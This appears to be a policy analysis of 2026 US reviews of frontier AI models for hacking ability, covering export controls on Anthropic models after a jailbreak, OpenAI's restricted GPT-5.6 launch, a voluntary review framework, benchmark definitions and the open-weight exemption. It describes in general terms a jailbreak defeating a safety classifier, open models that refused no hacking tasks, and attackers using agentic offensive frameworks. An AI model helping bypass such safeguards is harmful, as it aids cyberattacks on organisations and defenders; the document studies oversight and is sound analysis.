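The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after they began, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote to the company that a licence was "no longer required" to export either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The controls had imposed a government licence requirement on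 a commercial AI model less than a month after an order that disclaimed any intention of creating such a requirement.

In return, Anthropic had changed its safeguards. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests, and this stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests than before during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think that of the old ones, its testers were evidently less worried than the officials who had ordered the models offline.

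Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It promised to warn the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and to provide computing power and staff for joint research, and it offered to help write a common standard for the industry. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials about when its other partners, including foreign ones, could regain access to Mythos 5.

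The dispute led Anthropic to begin drafting a proposal for grading jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal would grade a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion, but in June Anthropic and the government had no agreed scale for rating it.

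### GPT-5.6: a limited release at the government's request

In late June, before the Anthropic dispute was over, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

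A source told Axios that the reason was GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" capability, and that officials wanted to be sure models that capable had adequate safeguards. No one had reported a jailbreak. Lutnick spoke to Altman on 24 June and wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), published with the limited release on 26 June, offers some support for the comparison. On ExploitBench, the test built on known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, the strongest version of GPT-5.6 was competitive with Mythos Preview while using about a third as many output tokens. In trials on Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI concluded that the model fell short of "Critical", a danger level in the company's safety policy.

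Officials therefore wanted a restricted release for a model that its developer had placed below that level. These positions are compatible, because OpenAI assessed whether the model could carry out whole attacks unaided, while the government seems to have assessed whether it was as capable as another model that had already caused alarm. OpenAI cautioned that "benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way a model may be used", and gave this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release.

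About 20 companies got access at first. In its post, OpenAI describes them as trusted partners whose names it had shared with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each one, and that OpenAI had expected a staggered launch, but not one this strict. OpenAI complied but said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from everyone, including defenders.

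CAISI then ran more tests, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that the model would go on general release on 9 July. The limited preview had lasted 13 days, and the government had been involved for about six weeks in all. Sacks had hoped that companies could cooperate without delaying their releases. In this first case the release was delayed, though the framework he was praising wasn't yet in operation.

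Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with officials and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He did not list the changes in the remarks Axios reported, so it is unclear whether the tests led OpenAI to fix a serious problem.

The two sides also disagreed about what had happened. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official denied it in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted". The official added that release timing was entirely up to the companies and that the order ruled out mandatory clearance. This describes the order accurately, but it is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's wish for every relevant agency to have "approved" the model, as Axios' source put it, and with a customer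 list that needed the government's consent.

### Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber: early access with no known dispute

Google's case was much quieter. On 21 July it announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a small, cheap model it had trained further to find, confirm and fix software flaws. Google planned to offer it only to governments and trusted partners, through its CodeMender security tool. The same day, it released a newer general model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, straight to the public.

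Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists this case with those of Anthropic and OpenAI and reports that Google gave the government access to the model before release. Google's announcements support only part of this account. Popa and Flynn (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, wrote that governments would get the model "soon" through the pilot programme. They did not mention a government test, a request to delay or any resulting change. They explained the restriction by the model's "dual-use nature", meaning its value to attackers as well as defenders.

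Based on the public evidence, Google chose a limited release for its own reasons, and officials may have had early access to the model. If they examined its safety, neither they nor Google has said how long the examination took or what they found.

The model is a useful test of what the order's definition would cover. It is small and would rank well below Google's best model on general capability. But when CodeMender called it up to five times for each report, the combined system was competitive with much larger models on CyberGym, the benchmark of past flaws in open-source software. One of Google's security teams used the model to find serious flaws in the company's systems within two hours, and the model wrote a reliable exploit that got past standard memory protections. A rule based on training computation would probably not have covered such a model, but a hacking benchmark might identify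 it if the testers ran it the way CodeMender does.

### What set off each review

Nothing public shows that a benchmark score started any of the three cases. The classified threshold did not yet exist, and neither the Commerce letter, as Anthropic describes it, nor the accounts of the GPT-5.6 request mention a pass mark. A safeguard failure started the Fable 5 case, but testers find many such failures in every model, and officials had to decide that this one justified a recall. They left GPT-5.5 on sale, although according to Anthropic's tests it could do the same things without a jailbreak. The recall decision was a political judgement in the sense that officials weighed a risk and made a choice, whether or not hostility to Anthropic played a part.

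The case of GPT-5.6 came closer to a capability trigger. Officials found the model similar to Mythos, which is something a benchmark can test. They may have relied on benchmark scores, and OpenAI had certainly briefed them on what the model could do. But "Mythos-like" describes a model by its resemblance to another, so it sets no fixed level of capability, and it would have meant something different by the autumn, when better models were out.

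A working benchmark would not have settled the Anthropic case either, because the result would have depended on whether testers left the safeguards on. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so testers who switched the safeguards off should have given both the same score. Testers who left them on would have scored Fable 5 much lower and might have cleared it, but that score would have held only until somebody bypassed the safeguards. The order directs agencies to assess the "cyber capabilities of AI models" and does not specify which test to run.

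The export controls may also have made other companies feel less free to refuse voluntary testing. Fear of the same treatment could help explain why OpenAI, two weeks after 12 June, accepted terms that it openly disliked. It cannot explain why OpenAI first cooperated, because the company's talks with the government began before that date. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress examine how the suspension of Anthropic's models might affect companies' compliance with the formally voluntary scheme.

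## August 2026: closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities

On 4 August 2026, White House officials met AI companies to go through the voluntary framework that the June order had called for. People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The order had instead used a classified threshold for hacking ability, and had not mentioned closed models or the state of the art. Officials have not publicly explained what "state of the art" means or how the two definitions fit together.

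### What officials told the companies

Forlini's sources said the companies at the meeting included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller ones, and The Daily Signal adds Google. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reports that the companies that attended agreed to the arrangement.

The document they discussed was probably short. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a little-known news site, summarises a government index of withheld records that lists a seven-page file called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Seven pages is enough for a definition, the terms of access and some rules on trusted partners, but is unlikely to be enough for a technical account of how to score a model. If officials have written such an account, it is more likely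 to be part of the classified benchmark.

Accounts differ on whether the text was final. An administration official had reportedly said it was complete by 1 August. Forlini's sources called it the current draft, and some of The Daily Signal's sources described a framework that would change as the technology developed.

Axios' sources said that the framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". Nolan's source said the same, though the two outlets may have spoken to some of the same people. Theresa Payton, a White House chief information officer under President George W. Bush, told The Daily Signal that nobody had a good understanding of what would get a model into trouble. In September, Axios reported that companies still didn't know how to engage the government or who would review their models. On 13 October, when the legal site Lawfare published Conner's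 *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

Officials may still have a more exact definition than the loose phrase the attendees heard. The order makes the threshold classified, so officials could not have shown it to company staff who lack security clearances. Or they may have no definition beyond that phrase.

### Rules for handling a model under review

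The framework seems to turn some of the order's protections for models under review into working rules. According to Axios, reviewers would keep the model in a high-security environment and record in detail who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes the security terms as "agreed-upon", so they may vary between companies.

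These rules matter because a stolen closed model would be as hard to control as an open-weight one. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract malicious actors. The risk is smaller if the government only uses the model through the developer's own service. The order requires "access", which DiMolfetta notes can mean either using that service or holding a copy of the model. The reported storage rule suggests the government will hold a copy in at least some cases.

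The least clear rule is that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own employees. That would be a large concession, because AI companies use their unreleased models for their own work. It would also address a gap that critics have found in many earlier proposals. But the rule might instead limit which government employees can use the model. No public text settles the question, but this reading fits the order better, because the order's protections against insider leaks apply to the access that developers give the government.

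Officials also set no public deadline for telling a developer whether its model qualifies. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advises technology companies, said in its note on the order that the lack of response times could make planning harder for developers. A company that waits two weeks for an answer and then gives the government 30 days loses about six weeks, unless it uses the time to prepare for launch.

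### How the definition might fit the classified threshold

The order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities." The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects the classified process to produce a definition. *New AI Executive Order*, from the law firm Jenner & Block, suggests that the benchmark could mark a move away from the computation thresholds that the federal government used before. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, a think tank's collection of comments, Brianna Rosen noted on the day of the signing that the order did not identify the factors that would decide which models it covered.

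The relationship between the August definition and the threshold can only be inferred. The simplest interpretation is that the definition describes the threshold in plain language. Under this interpretation, a model that reaches the NSA's threshold poses a national security risk, models that reach it usually have state-of-the-art capabilities, and the classified score always determines whether a model qualifies.

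The definition could also be read as adding conditions to the threshold, so that a model must reach the NSA's level and also be closed and state of the art. The exclusion of open-weight models gives this reading some support, because it already makes the framework narrower than the order.

Another possibility is that officials use "state of the art" to decide which models to test at all. The government has few testers, so running a classified benchmark on every model a company offers would make little sense. Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems, which fits this interpretation but fits the others nearly as well.

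Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a small model trained to find software flaws, could qualify if only the classified hacking score counts, but not if a model must also be state of the art in general ability.

The threshold may also change. The order directs agencies to "develop and maintain" the benchmarking process, so they presumably expect to revise the tests. If they raise the threshold whenever better models appear, it will work much like a "state of the art" rule, even though each version is a fixed score.

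Officials may have used the term "covered model" before they had finished defining it. The index that Bot Mutiny summarises lists 28 records, mostly emails to AI companies, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to "a covered model". The earliest is dated 25 June, more than a month before the framework and one day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6. The index does not name the model, and whoever compiled it in October may have applied the new term to older emails. If officials used the term in June, they probably relied on judgement, because the threshold wasn't due until August.

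"National security risks" may include more than hacking. Theo Bearman, another contributor to Rosen and O'Brien's collection, had urged the government to also consider chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, as well as a model's ability to speed up AI research. The reported wording would allow that, but the order provides only for a benchmark of hacking ability.

### Four readings of "state of the art"

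*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes "frontier" as "a moving relative benchmark". The same is true of "state of the art" in ordinary use. To apply it, an official has to choose a benchmark and decide how close to the best score a model must come to qualify. Existing rules resemble each of the main options for doing this.

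| Reading | What a model must do | Closest public rule |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Equal or beat the highest score so far | The EU AI Act's "high-impact capabilities" |
| Margin | Score within a set distance of the leader | A comparison test in the EU's Code of Practice |
| Fixed score | Reach a level that does not change | Computation thresholds, and company thresholds for hacking |
| Place on an index | Rank high enough on a scale that merges many benchmarks | The method proposed by the European Commission's research service |

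The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show they comply with the AI Act. It lists large-scale cyberattacks among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess, but it sets no hacking score. Each developer defines its own risk levels in terms of what a model can do.

The Code does contain a margin, but that margin relieves developers of duties. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed if the new model scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, and the developer has no reason to expect new dangers from it. Such a model needs less outside evaluation.

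The leading US companies have mostly described fixed levels of ability in words. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for hacking. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. One way for a model to be "Critical" is to build, without human help, working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems.

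The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set a level at which a model could cut the cost or resources of a high-impact cyberattack by a factor of ten or more. Google also sets a lower "alert threshold" that prompts further work before a model reaches that level. In 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for hacking.

The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set no formal threshold for hacking. They listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate with experts, and mentioned phased release as a possible response. In April 2026, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, which shows that a developer can restrict a model for this reason without a published score that requires it.

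None of these company thresholds is a benchmark score, so someone has to decide whether a target is "reasonably" well defended, or estimate what an attack would have cost without the model. In its system cards from late 2025 and early 2026, OpenAI described strong results on its puzzles, known-flaw tests and cyber ranges as necessary but not sufficient for a "High" rating. As a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in February 2026, without definite evidence that the model had reached that level.

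### A worked example with Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows how much the choice of reading matters. It combines the results of dozens of benchmarks into a single scale, on which OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's previous record of 169. Six days later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

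An official in mid-November could apply each reading to this index, using a margin of five points, a fixed score of 150, or a place in the top two.

| Model | Score | Record | Within 5 points | At least 150 | Top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | About 174 | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | No | Borderline | Yes | No |
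| GPT-5 | 150 | No | No | Yes | No |
| o3 | 147 | No | No | No | No |

GPT-6.2 Astra is the difficult case for the record reading. If its exact score were a fraction of a point below Fable 5.2's, a strict rule would exempt a model that is equally capable in practice. GPT-6 Astra is at the edge of the five-point margin, and because the newsletter's scores are rounded, the true gap could be slightly more or less than five points. Any clear increase in the record score would put GPT-6 Astra outside the margin.

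Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a five-point rise takes a little over four months (5 ÷ 14 = 0.36 years), so a rule with a five-point margin would cover a new model no more than about four months behind the leader.

The conversion from points to months holds only while the best score rises at the same pace. Epoch AI found in an earlier analysis that it rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024. At that pace, five points equaled seven and a half months of progress. Between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2, the best score rose 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 a year, so five points equaled only about three months. A rule that fixed the margin in points would therefore have become stricter about which models count as near the frontier, even if no one amended it. If officials fixed the margin in months instead, they would have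 to re-estimate the trend each time they applied the rule.

The index measures general ability rather than hacking. It combines tests of several subjects, including mathematics, science and programming, and a model can rank differently on it than on hacking tests. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend on hacking benchmarks, and a government that relied on a general index could have missed much of that lead.

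### How much of a ranking is chance

Two equally capable models will often get different scores on the same benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has 40 tasks, as Cybench does, and a model's true success rate on tasks of that kind is 80%. If each task is an independent trial, the standard error of the model's score is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 40), or about 6.3 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 12 points either way, so the model could score anywhere from 68% to 92%.

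The uncertainty is greater when an official compares two models, because both scores contain error. For two models with a true rate of 80%, the 95% margin on the difference between their scores is about 17.5 points. Under these assumptions, their scores would differ by at least three tasks, or 7.5 points, nearly half the time. A rule that covered only models within five points of the leader would then exempt the lower-scoring model purely by chance.

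Reading "state-of-the-art" as a record score has another problem, because the highest of several scores is likely to be a lucky one. If five models each had a true success rate of 80% on a 40-task benchmark, the best of their five scores would average about 87%, or 35 tasks. A sixth, equally capable model would have about a one in six chance of solving at least 35. A strict record rule would therefore usually exempt it from testing.

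Testers can reduce these errors by using more tasks. With 1,507 tasks, the number in CyberGym, the 95% margin at a success rate of 80% falls to about two percentage points. Testers can also compare models task by task. Both models face the same easy and hard puzzles, so some of the luck cancels out. In the joint tests of late 2024, this kind of comparison gave better evidence for o1's lead than the percentages did. Repeating the same 40 tasks many times helps less, because it averages out luck within each task, but the 40 tasks may still happen to suit one model better.

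An index that combines many benchmarks also has error. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.7, with a 90% confidence interval from 140.9 to 143.7. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 in March 2025, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. The intervals overlap, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead was not certain. They are 2.8 and 4.7 points wide, which is about as wide as a sensible margin might be.

All these figures describe only statistical error and leave out the effects of scaffolds and token budgets.

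### What a relative rule misses

A rule based on the best current model stops covering a given level of ability once other models surpass it, even though that ability is as dangerous as before. For testing before release, this matters most with developers who reach that level later. The government has already had a chance to examine the leading model, but when another company matches it months later, the new model may no longer count as state of the art, and the government may never examine it.

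Anthropic forecast that many other companies would match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. At a rate of 14 points a year, the best score on Epoch's index would rise by 7 to 14 points in that time. If hacking ability rose in step with general ability, a rule with a five-point margin would exempt most of the models that Anthropic was worried about, including any whose developers had weaker safeguards.

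Supporters of a relative rule can reasonably answer that a model that only repeats what others can already do adds less danger than the first of its kind, particularly if software makers have used the time in between to fix their flaws. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework reflects a version of this argument, since it lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic made a similar argument in June, when it pointed out that other models could find the same flaws as the jailbroken Fable 5.

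The answer is weaker when the earlier models are closed and well guarded. Attackers may then not have had the ability, and a later model with poor safeguards would be the first to give it to them. Whether a later model adds much danger therefore depends on who could use the earlier models and how well their safeguards held. Comparing scores does not measure either of these.

A relative rule also needs to specify which models to compare against. If officials count models that companies use only internally, a secret model could raise the standard so far that a weaker version could be sold without review. If they exclude internal models, the comparison may never include the developer's strongest system. In Rosen and O'Brien's collection, Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wanted the NSA's process to include internal models whether or not their developers planned to release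 them.

A relative rule still has practical advantages. It directs scarce testers to models whose abilities nobody has seen before, and it keeps their workload fairly steady as the technology improves. It also doesn't require anyone to predict which score will be dangerous in two years.

### What a fixed rule misses

A fixed score covers every model that reaches a given ability. If officials have evidence that models become much more useful to attackers above a certain level, a fixed score is a more natural rule than a relative one, because the danger at that level does not depend on how good the leading model is. It also helps companies plan. Axios reported that they wanted to know early whether models under development were likely to fall under the framework. A developer that knew the tests and the fixed score could check for itself, whereas under a relative rule its model's status might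 change because a rival released a better one. The US threshold is classified, so developers lose much of this advantage unless officials tell them the score.

The drawback is that a fixed rule covers more and more models over time. In the worked example, a threshold of 150 would have picked out only the leading models in August 2025. By November 2026 the record was 24 points higher, and the rule would have covered many models far from the frontier. The EU's computation threshold had the same problem.

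If followers tripled the number of qualifying models, testers would have about six to test at a time, instead of the two that Neil Chilson's count implied, and could give less attention to the strongest. Officials could raise the threshold to limit the number, but the rule would then stop covering older levels of ability, as a relative rule does.

The reported definition may combine a fixed threshold with a relative one. If "national security risk" means a fixed level of hacking ability and "state of the art" means being among the most capable models, a model would have to meet both conditions to be covered. The fixed threshold would exclude strong general models that are poor at hacking, and the relative one would keep the list of covered models short. But the relative threshold would also exclude dangerous models from slower developers, which is one of the coverage gaps that the Congressional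 Research Service expected if the government defined covered models narrowly.

### Models that lead only at hacking

Axios' sources did not say which capabilities must be state of the art. If officials mean general ability, the framework could exclude a specialised model that leads the world at hacking. OpenAI's security-focused GPT-5.5-Cyber, for example, narrowly beat the general GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos 5 on CyberGym, which suggests that specialisation can raise a model's hacking score but might barely change its score on a general index.

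If officials mean hacking ability by "state-of-the-art capabilities", they still have to choose which kind, because the best model at finding flaws may not be the best at exploiting them or at completing a long intrusion. A rule that covered the leader in any of these skills would include specialised models, but it would also cover more models. Averaging the skills into one score would cover fewer models but could miss one with a single outstanding and dangerous ability.

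The order's own wording handles specialised models better than the August definition does, because it refers only to "advanced cyber capabilities".

### Room for judgement

Given these difficulties, officials may have left the two terms vague on purpose. They could then review a model that falls just short of a required score but worries experts who have used it, and clear one that scored high through memorised answers. The European Commission has similar discretion, since it can designate a model below the computation threshold. OpenAI's precautionary decision on GPT-5.3-Codex was also a judgement, made without conclusive tests. The large errors in benchmark rankings also favour judgement, because a strict rule would often separate models by luck.

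Companies can't predict how officials will use their judgement, and officials can abuse it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's rules. The Center for American Progress, which usually disagrees with R Street about regulation, worried about a hypothetical case in which a president holds back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own.

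A wrong decision could also subject a company to more than a 30-day review. Wilson Sonsini considers a covered frontier model "a strong candidate" for export controls and adds that developers have little means of challenging the label. In an August letter to the administration, senators asked how it would classify models as national security risks and how a developer could appeal or fix a problem, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They argued that unpredictable restrictions on American models could push customers towards Chinese ones.

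## August to December 2026: why open-weight models were left out

The August framework exempts open-weight models, which developers cannot take back once released. Officials told companies about the exemption at the 4 August meeting. Axios reported that the text also bars any reading of it as a restriction on open models after their release. At the time, the best open-weight models were about four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. By December, an open-weight model had roughly matched Mythos 5, which the US government had forced off the market in June.

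### What officials exempted

The *Wall Street Journal* described the exemption as covering open models made by US companies. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that developers would submit only closed US models whose benchmark results show state-of-the-art ability in cybersecurity and hacking. This wording is more specific than the version Axios' sources gave, and it would cover a closed model that leads only at hacking. Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and thought Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part.

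The definition of a covered model exempts open models from review. The clause about released models matters less than it may seem to, because pre-release testing happens before the weights are public, and officials could have reviewed open models and still kept the clause. It mainly reassures companies that run or build on open models that officials will not use this framework against them.

The exemption may be temporary. The Daily Signal reported on 5 August that officials had told industry they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a summary of US press reports by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that exempt models might face review later if their capabilities jumped. The administration had announced no extension by early December. It had not published the framework either, so officials could have changed it without the public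 knowing. No public document specifies how capable a model would have to be to lose the exemption.

Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Nolan reports in Fortune that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model, or what would happen if they did.

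### Measuring the gap

CAISI and AISI have both tested Chinese open-weight models and compared them with earlier closed ones. In November 2025 CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model at its release but was behind the leading US models.

The next leader was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged it about as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to 91%.

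GLM-5.2 was well behind the strongest closed models of the time. It solved 39% of CAISI's set of difficult capture-the-flag tasks, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. On ExploitBench it scored 21% and Mythos Preview scored 57%.

The choice of benchmark can make an open model look closer to the frontier than it is. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI found GLM-5.2 14 percentage points behind Mythos Preview on a public software engineering test. On an unpublished test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 was 38 points behind Mythos Preview and did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Tuning to public tests could explain the larger gap, although the unpublished test may simply separate strong models better.

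In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's next major model. The figures in the table come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026), except the US average on ExploitBench, which comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
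|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in full code execution | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| "The Last Ones", average steps out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench gives credit for 16 kinds of progress, so Kimi K3 could score 32% without running code of its choice on the target. GLM-5.2's score here is a few points higher than in CAISI's report two weeks earlier, so small gaps on this test may not be meaningful. The gap between Kimi K3 and the leading US models is far too large for that variation to explain.

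Still, Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone gave it initial access and directed it to do so. AISI had said much the same of Mythos Preview in April, when Anthropic was withholding that model from the public. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's weights.

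Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described it as the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5. AISI tested both models on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences than its older ones, including real-time antivirus. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the easiest range in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Kimi K3.1 Pro also completed the second range once. Neither model completed the hardest range, "Zero Energy".

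With so few attempts, "comparable" is a loose description. A model with a true success rate of 50% would complete three or fewer of ten attempts about 17% of the time, so one of the two models could be much better than the other.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, "The Last Ones" | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
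| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, "The Last Ones" | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, combined hacking tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI, three new ranges | Claude Mythos 5 | About 4 months, or 5 until the weights were public |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months between open-weight and closed models for releases between January and September 2025. In July 2026 it estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, and in December it wrote that the gap had "broadly held". The best closed models had also improved. By 1 December two models had completed "Zero Energy", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Both were presumably closed, since AISI regards Kimi K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to reach even the June level.

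### The case for the exemption

If closed models always lead, a government can test them to learn what open models will probably be able to do some months later. AISI calls this gap preparation time for defenders. On this view, it makes sense for a government with few testers to assign them to the leading models, particularly as it can test an open-weight model after release without anyone's permission. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running the model on its own servers.

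Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is among the supporters who argue that open-weight models help to strengthen AI's security, according to the news site AskFuzz. Nvidia has a commercial interest as a major US developer of such models, and The Daily Signal notes that Huang met President Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before the framework meeting. But part of the argument has independent support. An organisation that relies on an open model need not worry that the developer will later change or withdraw it. An article in Lawfare reports that researchers are getting better at finding software flaws with open-weight models, even ones well behind the frontier.

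A more practical argument for leaving out open-weight models is that a voluntary framework depends on companies wanting the US government's goodwill, and a source told Axios that "China doesn't care about that." Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models. If only American open-weight developers submitted their models, testing would delay their releases but not those of their strongest competitors.

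Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden White House adviser, expected the exemption to give Chinese companies a "boost", because the best open models are largely Chinese and the review slows only closed American ones. This effect is probably small, because the 30-day limit is much shorter than the lag AISI measured.

The US government has other ways to act against Chinese models. The Commerce Department has considered putting their developers on the Entity List, which restricts dealings with named foreign organisations, and officials have discussed an advisory against using the models. These measures could keep Chinese models out of American companies, but would do little to stop a criminal who already has a copy from using it.

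### The case against it

The remedies officials used in June, withdrawing Fable 5 and limiting GPT-5.6 to selected companies, would not work on weights that people have already downloaded, so reviewing an open model after its release would be too late.

Open models' safeguards have been weak against hacking requests. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious questions, but it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI presented without a malicious framing. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the July tests, and AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of its tasks. CAISI adds that its tests used only prompts, so they understate how easily someone with the weights could misuse a model.

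Schneier, in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, argues that guardrails at the big AI companies will not work in the long term, because small, cheap open models will spread. This could support either reviewing open models before release or putting the effort into defence instead. The case for defence has some force, because reviewing American models would not stop a foreign developer from releasing an equally capable one.

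An open-weight model can be months behind the leading closed models and still do serious damage, as the July finding about Kimi K3 suggests. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found the model substantially more reliable in long operations than the open-weight models Irregular had tested before, although Kimi K3 did not turn its research on software flaws into a confirmed break-in. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model, open or closed, had scored above zero on Irregular's long scenarios. Campus Technology warned in August that treating open and closed models differently could become hard to justify as their hacking abilities converged.

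### What attackers were using in November

On 24 November the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks carried out with AI. Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that developers had built for authorised security testing and that lets an AI model run much of an attack by itself. The NCSC said that combining these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" now let attackers work quickly, persistently and at low cost (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers provide illicit access to models through the model developers' own services.

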